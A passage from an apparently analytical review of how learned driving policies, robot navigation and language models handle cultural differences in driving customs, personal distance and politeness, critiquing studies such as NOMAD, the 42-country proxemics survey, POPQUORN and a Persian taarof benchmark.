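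*Q* is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. The archetype Ψ describes what the action leads to along 12 learned features, with later moments counting for less. The culture vector *w* has one weight per feature, as in a linear reward.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Set all 12 weights to 1 and train a neural network to compute Ψ on the full German dataset. The network receives the car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision in eight directions over four consecutive frames. Training minimizes the squared error between the model's acceleration and the recorded driver's.
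2. Freeze the network and fit only the 12 weights to a small sample from the new country, either 1.33 percent of the Chinese data or 2.2 percent of the American data.
3. Drive in the new country with the German archetype and the new weights.

An invented example with two features, progress and spacing, shows how new weights change behavior. Suppose overtaking gives 5 units of progress and 1 of spacing, while staying behind gives 3 and 2. With both weights at 1, overtaking scores higher, 6 to 5. If refitting raises the weight on spacing to 3, staying behind scores higher, 9 to 8. The real features have no such names, so nobody can read a courtesy score from the 12 weights.

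Fitting 12 numbers takes far less data than training a whole network. The two samples come to roughly 90 and 110 kilometers of driving, if the percentages refer to distance and the datasets cover the 6,541 and 5,068 kilometers that Lu and colleagues report for testing.

The main test of safety preferences uses time to collision, normally the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speeds. The table gives the root-mean-square error against the recorded drivers on 100 randomly chosen cases. The local baseline is an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences, trained only on data from the target country.

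| Model | Local data used | Error in China | Error in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model, refitted weights | 1.33% (China), 2.2% (US) | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| Local LSTM | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Local LSTM | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

Refitting cuts the error by two-thirds in China and by more than 90 percent in the US. Lu and colleagues conclude that their method can reduce the need for local data by up to 98.67 percent, but there are several reasons to be cautious about that claim.

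The refitting may be correcting for congestion. The German model was trained on fast, flowing traffic, and the Chinese data contain a lot of slow traffic, so the new weights could reflect an adjustment to jams that German drivers would also make. The speed results support this explanation. Without any refitting, the German model averaged 2.2, 6.5 and 15.4 meters per second across the three groups of Chinese drivers, almost exactly the recorded drivers' averages. The model takes the current speed as an input and outputs a change to it, so it adopts the pace of the surrounding traffic. Refitting the weights on data from congested German highways would show how much of the adjustment is specific to China.

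The time-to-collision measure is also unusual. The published formula uses the size of the speed difference between two vehicles but ignores its direction, so a car pulling away counts the same as one closing in at that rate. It then adds the lengthwise and sideways values and averages over all neighboring vehicles. The result measures vehicle spacing and speed variation, which again depend heavily on congestion, and is a poor measure of how much risk a driver accepts.

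The baseline is also weak. A model trained only on German data beat an LSTM trained on 30 percent of the Chinese data, 5.5 seconds to 8.0. The LSTM was trained from scratch, while the proposed method had the entire German dataset to start from, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the 12-number split with the benefit of any prior training. The paper does not compare its method with an ordinary network trained on the German data and then fine-tuned on the same small local sample.

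Some of the reported numbers look like copying errors. For the transfer to China, the paper gives the same error for lengthwise acceleration as for lengthwise speed, and the same error for sideways acceleration as for sideways speed. The US results show the same matches, with different values. In the two sample cases, one Chinese and one American, three of the four acceleration errors are identical to four decimal places. Refitting also didn't reduce every error. In the comparison of driving styles in the US, it reduced the speed error from 2.3 to 0.09 meters per second but increased the acceleration error from 0.40 to 0.46 meters per second squared.

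The split between archetype and culture is an assumption. Because every weight is fixed at 1 during the German training, the network learns what is peculiar to German drivers along with what all drivers share. Reweighting can then change how much each feature counts, but it can't add a feature that the network didn't learn from the German data. A custom like the Pittsburgh left would need such a feature, since it depends on the traffic light and on which car is first in line, and neither is among the network's inputs. People drive on the right in all three countries, so the experiments also didn't test transfer to places where people drive on the left.

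Lu and colleagues show that a small local sample can bring a foreign model closer to local recordings, but they do not show that culture explains the remaining difference.

### Learning a city from its map

Wang and colleagues, who measured the traffic densities (a different Wang from the roundabout study), tried to do without local demonstrations. Their method, NOMAD, is based on the hypothesis that much of the difference between good driving in one city and in another comes from the map.

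NOMAD starts with behavior cloning on 3,200 nine-second recordings from the source city, in the main experiment Boston. It then builds a simulator from a map of the target city, Singapore, and fills it with vehicles at random starting points, using estimates of speed limits and traffic density. Every vehicle runs a copy of the same policy, an arrangement called self-play. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Training maximizes

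$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The first term is the performance objective that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm computes from those points. The second keeps the driving humanlike by penalizing the new policy for moving away from π₀, the policy cloned from Boston drivers. This penalty grows when the new policy stops taking actions that were likely under π₀, and λ sets its strength. When the researchers trained a policy in Singapore without any human data, it reached its goal about 99 percent of the time but scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on realism.

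The realism score measures how probable the recorded local drivers' speeds, distances and road positions are under the policy's simulated runs. The researchers computed it from Singapore recordings only for evaluation. The table shows the results on 800 held-out Singapore scenarios.

| Policy | Reached its goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a constant velocity | 19% | 0.61 |
| Cloned from Boston drivers, zero-shot | 42% | 0.68 |
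| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| Boston policy after NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded drivers' actions, rounded to the steps the policy can take | 88% | 0.81 |

Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in a new place without training it on data from that place. The range for NOMAD covers versions saved at different points in training, which trade some realism for success.

The policy cloned from Boston driving reaches its goal 55.8 percent of the time in Boston and 42 percent in Singapore, a drop of about 13 points. NOMAD raises the Singapore rate to about 90 percent, a gain of more than 45 points, so much of the improvement must come from fixing weaknesses in the cloned policy that would cause failures in any city. The map used for self-play also matters. A policy trained by self-play in Boston and then moved to Singapore did better than the plain Boston policy but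 leveled off well below NOMAD.

The difference in driving side explains few of the failures when policies move between Boston and Singapore. Wang and colleagues tested this by mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept right. If driving side had been the main problem, the Boston policy should have done about as well there as at home, but its success rate rose only from 42.3 to 44.0 percent. A Singapore policy moved to Boston had a similarly small gain on a mirrored map, from 36.7 to 38.2 percent. Driving side did cause problems in individual runs, including a head-on crash in Singapore between two cars that both drifted to their right.

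The failure breakdown points to the roads instead. In Singapore, the Boston policy left the road in 36.0 percent of runs, ran out of time in another 20.5 percent, and collided without leaving the road in 1.2 percent. After NOMAD, it left the road in 0.9 percent of runs and ran out of time in 6.5 percent. Singapore's lanes are often narrower, and the paper shows Boston-trained cars drifting off them. The paper gives no such breakdown for the Boston policy in Boston, so some of the departures may reflect poor cloning more than unfamiliar roads. NOMAD's gains were also comparable between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right in both cities.

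Most of this test has little to do with norms between drivers. The typical Singapore scenario lasts nine seconds and contains three vehicles, only about half of them moving, so a policy can do well without ever handling a conflict over who goes first.

The realism score combines separate measures, which moved in different directions during training. The policy became much better at staying on Singapore's roads, with scores rising from about 0.55 to above 0.87. Its speed and acceleration became less like those of Singapore's drivers, with scores falling from about 0.51 to 0.42. Its interactions with other vehicles came no closer to theirs, with scores staying roughly level. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy kept the safe interaction patterns it had learned in Boston.

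Self-play is unlikely to teach the policy local custom. When two cars meet, the reward is the same whichever goes first, as long as both reach their goals, much as with the two pedestrians choosing a side in a corridor. The copies of the policy only have to agree with one another, and the penalty pulls them toward whatever Boston drivers do. Nothing would push a policy adapted to a map of Pittsburgh toward the Pittsburgh left, and the inputs the researchers describe (the car's own state, nearby vehicles and the road) don't include traffic lights.

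The researchers checked whether the policies had invented private conventions. They trained five separately and mixed them in the same traffic, and success barely changed. But all five started from the same Boston policy under the same penalty, so they may have been compatible because they shared Boston's habits. In another test, the other cars followed their recorded Singapore paths. The adapted policy succeeded less often there than among its own copies, though still far more often than the unadapted one. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its merges relied on other cars cooperating, which the recorded cars didn't do. But the recorded cars couldn't react at all, so the drop could come from that or from a difference in driving customs.

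A policy trained on Singapore demonstrations and then through self-play did only modestly better than NOMAD. Local custom may make little difference in these scenarios, or the scores may not reflect it. Wang and colleagues say that the realism score doesn't directly assess horn use, signaling or courtesy gestures, and they list local driving culture among the things a map alone can't easily capture. Their claim of needing no local demonstrations holds for the training itself. But the maps had no speed limits, so the researchers substituted the fastest starting speed recorded on each segment, which gave local drivers some influence on how fast the simulated traffic moved.

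### What companies report from Japan, the United States and London

Companies have much more driving data than the academic studies do. However, the evidence below is the companies' own account, some of it relayed by the trade press, and it lacks the controls needed to separate the effects of driving customs from those of the roads.

Wayve, a British company that trains a single neural network to drive, has made the boldest claims about transfer. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model through 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, with a human supervisor and no retraining for any region. This is a weaker claim than zero-shot transfer in the sense used here. Wayve's test cars had never driven in 62 percent of the cities, but only 14 percent, about 13 cities, had no earlier data from any source. The company's training fleets were in London,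 the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so the model had already trained on traffic from both sides of the road and all three continents. In February, Wayve (2026) reported driving "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in a single year.

The 2025 announcement gives no figure for how often the supervisors took over. It also doesn't compare the 13 new cities with the others, which would have been the most useful result for judging transfer.

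Wayve used local data when it moved to the United States. The company claims that 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought the system close to its performance in Britain, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Automotive World reports that the system learned to read American road signs, turn right on red, merge onto freeways and make unprotected left turns. Most of these skills depend on law and road design, though an unprotected left turn also depends on how oncoming drivers behave. The local data evidently helped, since pass rates on new scenarios rose significantly as the training data grew from 10 to 500 hours, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. In Japan, by contrast, Wayve said that its system completed its first drives on day one without maps or re-engineering, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025).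 But Japan drives on the left, as Britain does, and completing a supervised drive is weak evidence that the system fits in with local drivers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities and funds the NOMAD paper's lead author, moves into new countries more slowly. In London, trained local professionals first drove its cars for tens of thousands of miles (Waymo, 2026). Waymo used that mileage to train the system in a simulated London, and in April 2026 it announced the start of autonomous driving with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, from September 2026, describes a year of autonomous driving in Tokyo, supervised by crews from Nihon Kotsu, a local taxi company. Driverless rides are due in 2027 if regulators approve.

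Waymo would need local miles in Tokyo even if drivers there behaved exactly like drivers in Phoenix, because it has to check its maps, satisfy regulators and catch rare dangers. Its caution therefore doesn't show how much of driving is custom. But the president of Nihon Kotsu says his drivers spent the year helping the system adapt to Tokyo's roads, and supervisors who drive there professionally are well placed to notice when the car does something legal that local drivers don't expect.

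## How do personal distance and walking conventions vary, and what do robots learn from them?

Pedestrians have no lane markings and few laws about how close they may come to one another, so a robot that moves among them has to learn from custom which side to pass on and how much room to leave. A compromise between groups may work for distance, though not for passing sides. How well it works depends on how much preferred distances differ between groups compared with how much they differ among people in the same group.

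### Hall's zones

In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward Hall used the term proxemics for the study of how people use space. He divided the distance between two people into four zones. Intimate distance, up to 46 centimeters, suits close relationships, and personal distance, from 46 to 122 centimeters, suits friends. Next come social distance, for more formal dealings, and then public distance. He placed the boundaries where people's perception of each other changes. At intimate distance, for example, vision blurs and people notice each other's heat and smell.

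Hall acknowledged that he based these figures on a small group of friends, upper-middle-class professionals in the eastern United States. He did not expect the figures to hold everywhere. He thought people in the "contact" cultures of southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries stand closer and touch more than people in the "noncontact" cultures of North America, northern Europe and Asia.

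Later writers even report different numbers for the same distance zones. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, put the start of public distance at 210 centimeters, while Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020), in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, put it at 12 feet, or about 3.7 meters. An engineer who programs these zones into a robot could use either figure, depending on the source.

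### Preferred distances in 42 countries

In 2013, Sorokowska and her colleagues surveyed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimeters. They imagined being A and marked the point where B should stop for a conversation to stay comfortable. They did this with B as a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person.

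Jarrett (2017), in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, reads national averages from the published chart. The average distance people preferred to keep from strangers ranged from about 80 centimeters in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, and English participants were near the middle, at about a meter. Norway had the lowest average for close persons, at about 40 centimeters. Croatians preferred 76 centimeters from a close person, nearly as much as Argentinians preferred from a stranger.

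Hall's two kinds of culture fit these results poorly. Argentina and Peru were among the three countries with the smallest distances from strangers, as he would have predicted, but Saudi Arabia was among the three with the largest. Bulgaria and Romania, which share a border, were near opposite ends of the range. A robot that adjusted its distance by continent would stand too close or too far away in several of these countries.

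The paper also gives overall averages of 135.1, 91.7 and 31.9 centimeters for strangers, acquaintances and close persons, but these would mislead anyone looking for a default setting. The last figure can't be the overall average, because it is lower than every country's average. All three match the intercepts of the paper's regressions, which are the values the formulas give when age, temperature and every other predictor are zero. A robot set to keep 135 centimeters from strangers would suit the average Romanian but stand much farther away than people in most of the other countries preferred.

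Age and sex made little difference. Women preferred about 4 centimeters more distance from strangers than men did, and about 3 more from acquaintances, although most earlier studies had found that women prefer to be closer. People 50 years older preferred about 4 centimeters more distance from acquaintances and close persons, but age had no clear effect on distance from strangers.

Climate had a larger estimated effect. Each extra degree of average yearly temperature was associated with 0.8 centimeters less distance from strangers and 1.3 centimeters more from close persons. Between two countries 15 degrees apart, that comes to 12 centimeters less from strangers and 19 centimeters more from close persons. But the researchers tested six national characteristics, including wealth and disease, against three distances, and about one of those 18 tests should pass the usual 5 percent threshold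 by chance. Of the two temperature results, only the one for close persons is strong enough to survive a correction for this.

### Variation within a country

*Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that people in Croatia, which had the largest sample (614 people), wanted an average of 108.9 centimeters between themselves and a stranger, with a standard deviation of 28.7. The range within one standard deviation of that average is 80 to 138 centimeters, which is almost exactly the range between Argentina's average and Romania's. If the answers follow a bell curve, about a third of Croatians fall outside it.

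If preferences varied as much within every country as they do in Croatia, a random Romanian would want more room than a random Argentinian about 93 percent of the time. A random Croatian would want more room than a random English person only about 59 percent of the time, barely above chance. So nationality helps predict how much room people want when comparing countries at opposite extremes, but is nearly useless for those in the middle. This may be why *Seat Choice in a Crowded Café* describes the same survey as showing fairly strong agreement between countries about distance from strangers.

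The national averages are also uncertain. Romania's comes from 56 people, 48 of them women. The imbalance matters little, since a difference of 4 centimeters between men and women would shift the average by only 1 or 2 centimeters. Chance could shift the average by 7 or 8 centimeters either way. Recruitment is a bigger worry, because the researchers found participants through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls, and people recruited this way may not resemble the rest of the country.

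More important for robots, the survey recorded the distances people said they would want, and Sorokowska and colleagues caution that actual behavior might differ. Findings from the pandemic support this caution. Croy, Heller and colleagues analyzed nearly 14,000 responses from two international surveys, one before the pandemic and one from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had risen in every country, and by 54 percent overall, yet participants also reported touching other people more than before.

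If the average distance Croatians keep from strangers rose by 54 percent, it would go from 109 centimeters to 168, well above Romania's earlier figure. The year of a recording could therefore matter as much as the country, and a dataset from 2021 may not reflect the distances people keep in 2026.

### Single-file walking in India, Germany and France

Walking experiments measure how people behave instead of relying on the preferences they state. In *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009) had people walk in single file around a loop 17.3 meters long. The corridor was too narrow for overtaking, and they told participants not to push. They filmed groups of up to 34 people in India and compared them with groups of the same sizes from an earlier German experiment in a corridor of the same shape.

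People walking alone moved at nearly the same speed, 1.27 meters per second in India and 1.24 in Germany, a difference well within chance. The difference appeared when the loop filled up. At every density, the Indian walkers went a little faster. The researchers described the gap to the person in front, *h*, as a straight line in the walking speed *v*:

$$h=a+bv$$

Here *a* is the gap left when people stop, which the researchers call minimum personal space, and *b* is how much the gap grows with each extra meter per second. Minimum personal space was 22 centimeters in India and 36 in Germany. The Indian walkers also added less room as they sped up. They moved in a less orderly way, with more variation in speed and spacing, but more of them passed a given point in the same time.

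*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) adds France and recalculates the German line. The table uses that paper's values, and the last column applies the formula to a loop of about 25 people.

| Country | Minimum space *a* | Extra gap per m/s, *b* | Speed when the gap is 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.45 m | 0.75 s | 0.33 m/s |
| Germany | 0.37 m | 1.01 s | 0.33 m/s |
| India | 0.22 m | 0.89 s | 0.54 m/s |

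France and Germany differ considerably in the first two columns, but at this density the differences cancel out and their walkers move at the same speed. The Indian group is still clearly faster. Comparing countries on one coefficient at a time can therefore suggest a cultural difference that hardly shows up in how people walk. The French study concluded that there seems to be "a kind of universality" in pedestrian behavior.

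Chattaraj and colleagues believe that culture is one cause of the difference between India and Germany, and that the Indian walkers were less concerned about other people's personal space. Other differences between the groups may also have contributed, since the Indian group was all male and walked clockwise, while the German group was mixed and walked the other way. The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat 139 Indian crossings of the measuring strip and 170 German ones as separate observations, though the same people went around repeatedly and each person's speed depended on the person in front. In effect, the experiment compares one Indian group with one German group, and Chattaraj and colleagues ask for more experiments with other cultures and other mixes of people.

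The formula shows that a learning model needs walking speeds to interpret the gaps between people. According to the 2009 coefficients, a German walking at 0.3 meters per second and an Indian walking at 0.5 both keep about 67 centimeters from the person ahead. A model given only the gaps can't distinguish a difference in norms from a difference in crowding, a problem that also affected the highway data from Germany and China.

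### Which side people pass on

Watching people walk one way around a loop doesn't show which side they choose when passing oncoming walkers. The best evidence on that is still the Bordeaux corridor experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues and the Osaka passage recordings analyzed by Zanlungo and colleagues. Each covers one place, so together they show that opposite conventions exist, but not how strictly people in other cities follow them.

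*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) cites research on narrow passages suggesting that people may accept a robot coming close on one side but not on the other. If so, keeping the right distance can't fully make up for choosing the wrong side.

### Do human distances carry over to robots?

The distances people keep from each other might not apply to robots. A person may want more room from a robot because its movements are hard to predict, or less because it isn't a stranger in the usual sense. Researchers have studied the role of culture in these preferences for more than a decade, including Eresha, Häring and colleagues in *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (2013). Brown and colleagues reviewed work on robots' approach distances and concluded that no single distance is right, because people's preferences can vary with the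 situation, their culture and their personality.

Some of the pattern carries over to robots. In the two experiments of *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, a robot passed a person at various distances and on various sides, and the person rated how comfortable it felt. Comfort rose with distance, as it would with a human passerby. But people disliked a robot passing behind them more than one passing in front, especially if it was humanoid, so the comfortable zone wasn't a circle. A single radius taken from a survey about conversations would not capture this difference.

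A robot needs to do more than keep a comfortable distance to fit in. Brown and colleagues filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. The robots were technically competent, but they failed to adjust to people's movements and to recognize who was walking with whom. Pedestrians avoid cutting between two people who are together, even when the gap is wide. A robot that measures only its distance to each individual may choose that gap as the best route.

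The evidence therefore supports giving robots some notion of personal space and expecting that space to vary, but not copying the survey's figures, such as 140 centimeters for Romania and 80 for Argentina, into their settings.

### How a distance enters a navigation policy

*A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods for steering a robot among people into those that plan paths by looking ahead, those that treat people and objects as sources of repelling forces, and those that learn from data. In the first two, an engineer can specify personal space directly, as a penalty or a force that grows as the robot gets closer to someone.

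A written-in distance is not necessarily the distance the robot keeps. Suppose a robot swerves around a standing person, with *L* meters in which to move out and the same again to move back. Leaving a clearance of *d* lengthens its path by roughly *d*²/*L*. If the engineer penalizes any clearance below a target *D*, with weight *w*, the robot minimizes

$$C(d)=\frac{d^2}{L}+w\,(D-d)^2$$

The best clearance is *d* = *wLD*/(1 + *wL*). With a target *D* of 1.2 meters, a weight *w* of 1 and a distance *L* of 2 meters to swerve in, the robot passes at 0.8 meters. Even if the target came from a careful study of local norms, the robot gives up a third of it to shorten its path. An engineer who wants the full 1.2 meters has to make it a constraint instead.

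In inverse reinforcement learning, the problem is reversed, and the learner has to infer the target and the weight from the clearances. A target of 1.2 meters with a weight of 1 gives a clearance of 80 centimeters, but so does a target of 88 centimeters with a weight of 5. If all the demonstrations allow 2 meters for the swerve, the learner can't use them to distinguish these two rewards. With 4 meters, the first reward gives a clearance of 96 centimeters and the second gives 84.

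A learner can also mistake differences in space for differences in culture. If demonstrators in two cities all have the first reward, they pass at 60 centimeters in a cluttered city, where they have 1 meter to swerve in, and at 96 centimeters in an open one, where they have 4 meters. A learner that takes the clearance as the norm would infer two norms, even though the demonstrators share the same one. To avoid this, it needs the layout as an input and recordings from both tight and open places in each city.

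Behavior cloning has no separate term for distance. The policy copies the clearance the demonstrators left, their speeds and the side they kept to, so an engineer who moves the robot to another country has no setting to adjust. Training with squared error on data pooled from several groups also averages their distances.

The distances a robot learns depend mostly on where its demonstrations come from. A robot trained on the campus recordings that Han and colleagues used can learn only the distances people keep on that campus, and mirroring the scenes doesn't change those distances. The ACME recordings come from robots that people steered in five countries, so they can be used to compare distances between countries, but a person steering a robot may leave a different gap than they would on foot.

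Brown and colleagues note that field studies of delivery robots repeatedly find that passersby make way for the robots and adapt to their movements. Some of the space around a robot in its recordings is therefore there because people moved aside. A policy trained on those recordings may come to depend on people doing so, and a test that counts only collisions and arrivals would still score that policy as a success.

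### What a wrong distance would cost

The survey figures allow a rough estimate of how well a distance that a robot learned in one country would suit people in another. This assumes that the robot approaches strangers to talk to them, that people want the same distance from it as from a human stranger, and that answers vary as much within every country as they do in Croatia. The table gives the share of people whose stated minimum distance the robot would keep.

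| Distance the robot keeps | Argentina | Croatia | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 cm, the Croatian average | 84% | 50% | 14% |
| 146 cm | 99% | 90% | 58% |
| 177 cm | over 99% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that learned the Croatian average would come too close for 86 percent of Romanians. It would also come too close for half of Croatians, because the answers are minimum distances and half the people want more than the average. In this example, a robot that keeps 146 centimeters in Romania comes too close for fewer people than one that keeps the local average of 140. Any learner that aims for the average makes the same mistake everywhere.

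These percentages are inferred from what people marked on paper. Measuring the harm would require training a robot on demonstrations from one culture, testing it among people from another, and comparing it with a locally trained robot in the same space. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate discomfort caused by a foreign norm from discomfort with robots in general.

The table also doesn't show the drawbacks of extra distance, because participants marked only how close was too close. In an open lobby, extra distance has almost no drawback until it makes conversation awkward. In a crowd, it can keep a robot from walking with other people. The walkers in the German and Indian loops were often about 70 centimeters apart, so a robot that kept at least 146 centimeters away could not have joined them. Brown and colleagues write that robots tend to stop, often abruptly, when they can't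 find a path that keeps enough distance, and the people nearby may not know whether the robot is waiting for them to go first.

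## How does politeness vary, and what do language agents learn from pooled judgments?

Politeness can't be measured in centimeters, as personal distance can, so researchers usually ask people to rate how polite a message sounds. Language agents, programs that write or talk to people, can learn manners from these ratings. Two groups may judge the same sentence differently, but a model trained on their pooled ratings learns a single score for it.

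### Face and social position

The best-known theory of politeness comes from the anthropologists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and revised it in 1987. It starts from "face," the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Many ordinary acts threaten face. A request, for example, threatens the listener's negative face, and a criticism threatens their positive face.

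Brown and Levinson describe politeness as a way of softening these threats. Positive politeness builds rapport ("You're so good at this, could you take a look?"), while negative politeness plays down the imposition ("Sorry to bother you, but might you have a moment?"). In their account, the softening an act needs is the sum of the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and the size of the imposition. Cultures can weigh these factors differently and still share the same logic.

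In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, Matsumoto (1988) questioned whether this logic fits Japanese. She argued that Japanese speakers care more about their position in a group and its acceptance of them than about protecting their own territory. Sachiko Ide (1989) stressed that Japanese speakers choose many polite forms by discerning what the situation calls for rather than strategically. For example, "Today is Saturday" threatens nobody's face, but the speaker still has to choose an ending, typically *da* with a close friend and *desu* with a teacher.

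According to Haugh (2005), scholars of Chinese, Korean and other languages have made similar objections, mostly that negative face reflects an Anglo-American ideal of autonomy. Pizziconi replies in *Re-examining politeness, face and the Japanese language* that the Japanese scholarship has polarized the debate by treating speakers of some languages as choosing strategies and speakers of others as only obeying social rules.

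The dispute affects what data a model needs. A model can learn a lot from the wording of a request if politeness is mostly strategy, but it also needs to know who is speaking to whom if politeness mostly marks social position. Labelers for the two large datasets described next were not given the rank of either person.

### Differences between four languages

For *Comparing Styles across Languages* (2023), Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues collected 5,700 short passages in each of four languages from Wikipedia pages where editors discuss changes to articles. Three native speakers rated each passage from −2 (rude) to 2 (polite), and the average became its label. The researchers then trained a separate model for each language to predict the ratings, and measured how much each kind of word or sentence contributed to the predictions.

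| | English | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| "Thank you," "sorry" | Polite | Polite | Polite | Polite |
| "Please" | Not a sign of politeness | Not a sign of politeness | Polite | Not a sign of politeness |
| "By the way" | Polite | Rude | Polite | Rude |
| Yes/no questions | Polite | Mildly rude | Mildly rude | Mildly rude, more than in the others |

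The largest gap, between Japanese and Chinese, is a little over half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random Japanese passage gets a higher rating than a random Chinese one about 65 percent of the time. English and Spanish hardly differ. We can't tell from the averages whether Japanese editors write more politely or Japanese labelers grade more generously, because each labeler rated only their own language. Having bilingual labelers rate passages in both languages could help separate the two explanations.

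The lower rows of the table are more useful for an agent that writes messages, but what they show depends on the setting. "Please" probably scores badly because editors use it in rebukes, such as telling someone to please read the archives. The rows also describe what the models learned, and the models' predictions correlated with the labels at only about 0.65.

Havaldar and colleagues trained a separate model for each language so that it would learn that language's politeness norms. A pooled model that did not distinguish between languages would learn that a yes/no question is roughly neutral, although English speakers hear it as polite and Chinese speakers as slightly rude.

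### Differences within the United States

People who share a country and a language also disagree about politeness. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 25,042 politeness ratings from 506 Americans. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each person imagined receiving 50 emails from a colleague and rated them from 1 to 5. The emails came from the energy company Enron, and other participants had rewritten many of them to sound more polite.

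| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Rewritten emails, compared with originals | +0.8 |
| Labelers aged 50–54, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 |
| Black labelers, compared with Asian labelers | +0.19 |
| Labelers with a college degree, compared with high school only | −0.15 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.04 |

Rewriting an email changed its rating far more than the labeler's background did. The largest demographic difference, for age, was less than half the rewriting effect.

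The demographic differences are also less certain than the published statistics suggest. The analysis accounts for differences between emails but not for differences in how strict labelers are, so it treats one person's 50 ratings as nearly independent. A sample like this would include roughly 65 Black and 30 Asian labelers. If labelers' strictness had a standard deviation of half a point, the standard error of the difference between those groups would be about 0.11, not the reported 0.03, and a gap of 0.19 could be due to chance. The age results look noisy too. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 25–29 rated emails 0.29 points higher, those 30–34 only 0.08 higher, and those 45–49 0.30 higher.

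If one group rates every message 0.19 higher than another, the ranking stays the same, so an agent choosing between messages would still pick the same one. Its choice could change if the groups rank the messages differently. The analysis estimates only one overall shift for each group, so it would miss a group that preferred warm emails to formal ones but gave the same average rating as everyone else.

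### What a model learns from the average

Suppose an assistant has to ask a colleague to check a report, and it can send one of three drafts. Group A dislikes messages that presume too much, while group B dislikes ones that sound distant. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 to 5.

| Draft | Group A | Group B | Average, equal groups | Average, 55% group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged: "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but might you possibly have time to check this report?" | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.65 |
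| Warm: "You're brilliant at these! Check this one for me?" | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.35 |
| Plain: "Could you check this report?" | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Group A finds the hedged draft polite, but group B finds it cold. A model trained on both groups' ratings with squared error learns the average rating for each draft, so it scores the plain draft highest, even though that draft is neither group's favorite. This holds as long as each group supplies between 40 and 60 percent of the ratings. Outside that range, the model scores the larger group's favorite highest, which is the draft the smaller group likes least.

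Training on comparisons gives a different result. With 55 percent of labelers in group A, the hedged draft beats each of the others in 55 percent of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first, no matter how cold it sounds to group B.

The plain draft is a reasonable compromise, but it has the best average only because both groups find it fairly good. If both rated it 3 instead of 3.8, its average would fall below the other two drafts' averages, and the model would learn the larger group's preference.

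### Which culture's politeness do language models default to?

In Iran, a taxi driver may end a ride by saying "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. This is part of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness that includes refusing offers and deflecting compliments. A model can't compromise between this norm and one that allows accepting the offer, because it has to either accept the free ride or decline it.

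*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) uses 450 role-play scenarios to test whether language models follow taarof. About 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof, and the rest call for a direct response. The researchers drew the expected behaviors from scholarly and cultural sources, and native speakers reviewed them. GPT-4 then compared each response with the expected behavior. In a check of 50 responses, its judgments matched human ones 94 percent of the time.

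The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. When prompted in English with Iran named as the setting, they responded appropriately in 34 to 42 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof and in 76 to 93 percent of those that didn't. This pattern suggests that the models tend to be direct, since models that were merely confused should have done poorly on both. In the scenarios that called for taarof, 11 native Persian speakers responded appropriately 81.8 percent of the time and 11 non-Iranians 42.3 percent, so the models did about as well as the non-Iranians.

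Translating the scenarios into Persian helped the three larger models much more than naming Iran did. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, and Claude gained 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained only 12.8 and 11.0. Removing "in Iran" from the English prompts barely affected the larger models, but it lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that they didn't use when prompted in English, even when the prompt named Iran.

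The models gave some correct responses for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6 percent of scenarios when the user was a woman and 30.9 percent when the user was a man, although the expected behavior was the same for both. The models often justified insisting on paying by saying that men should pay, which isn't the rule the scenarios tested.

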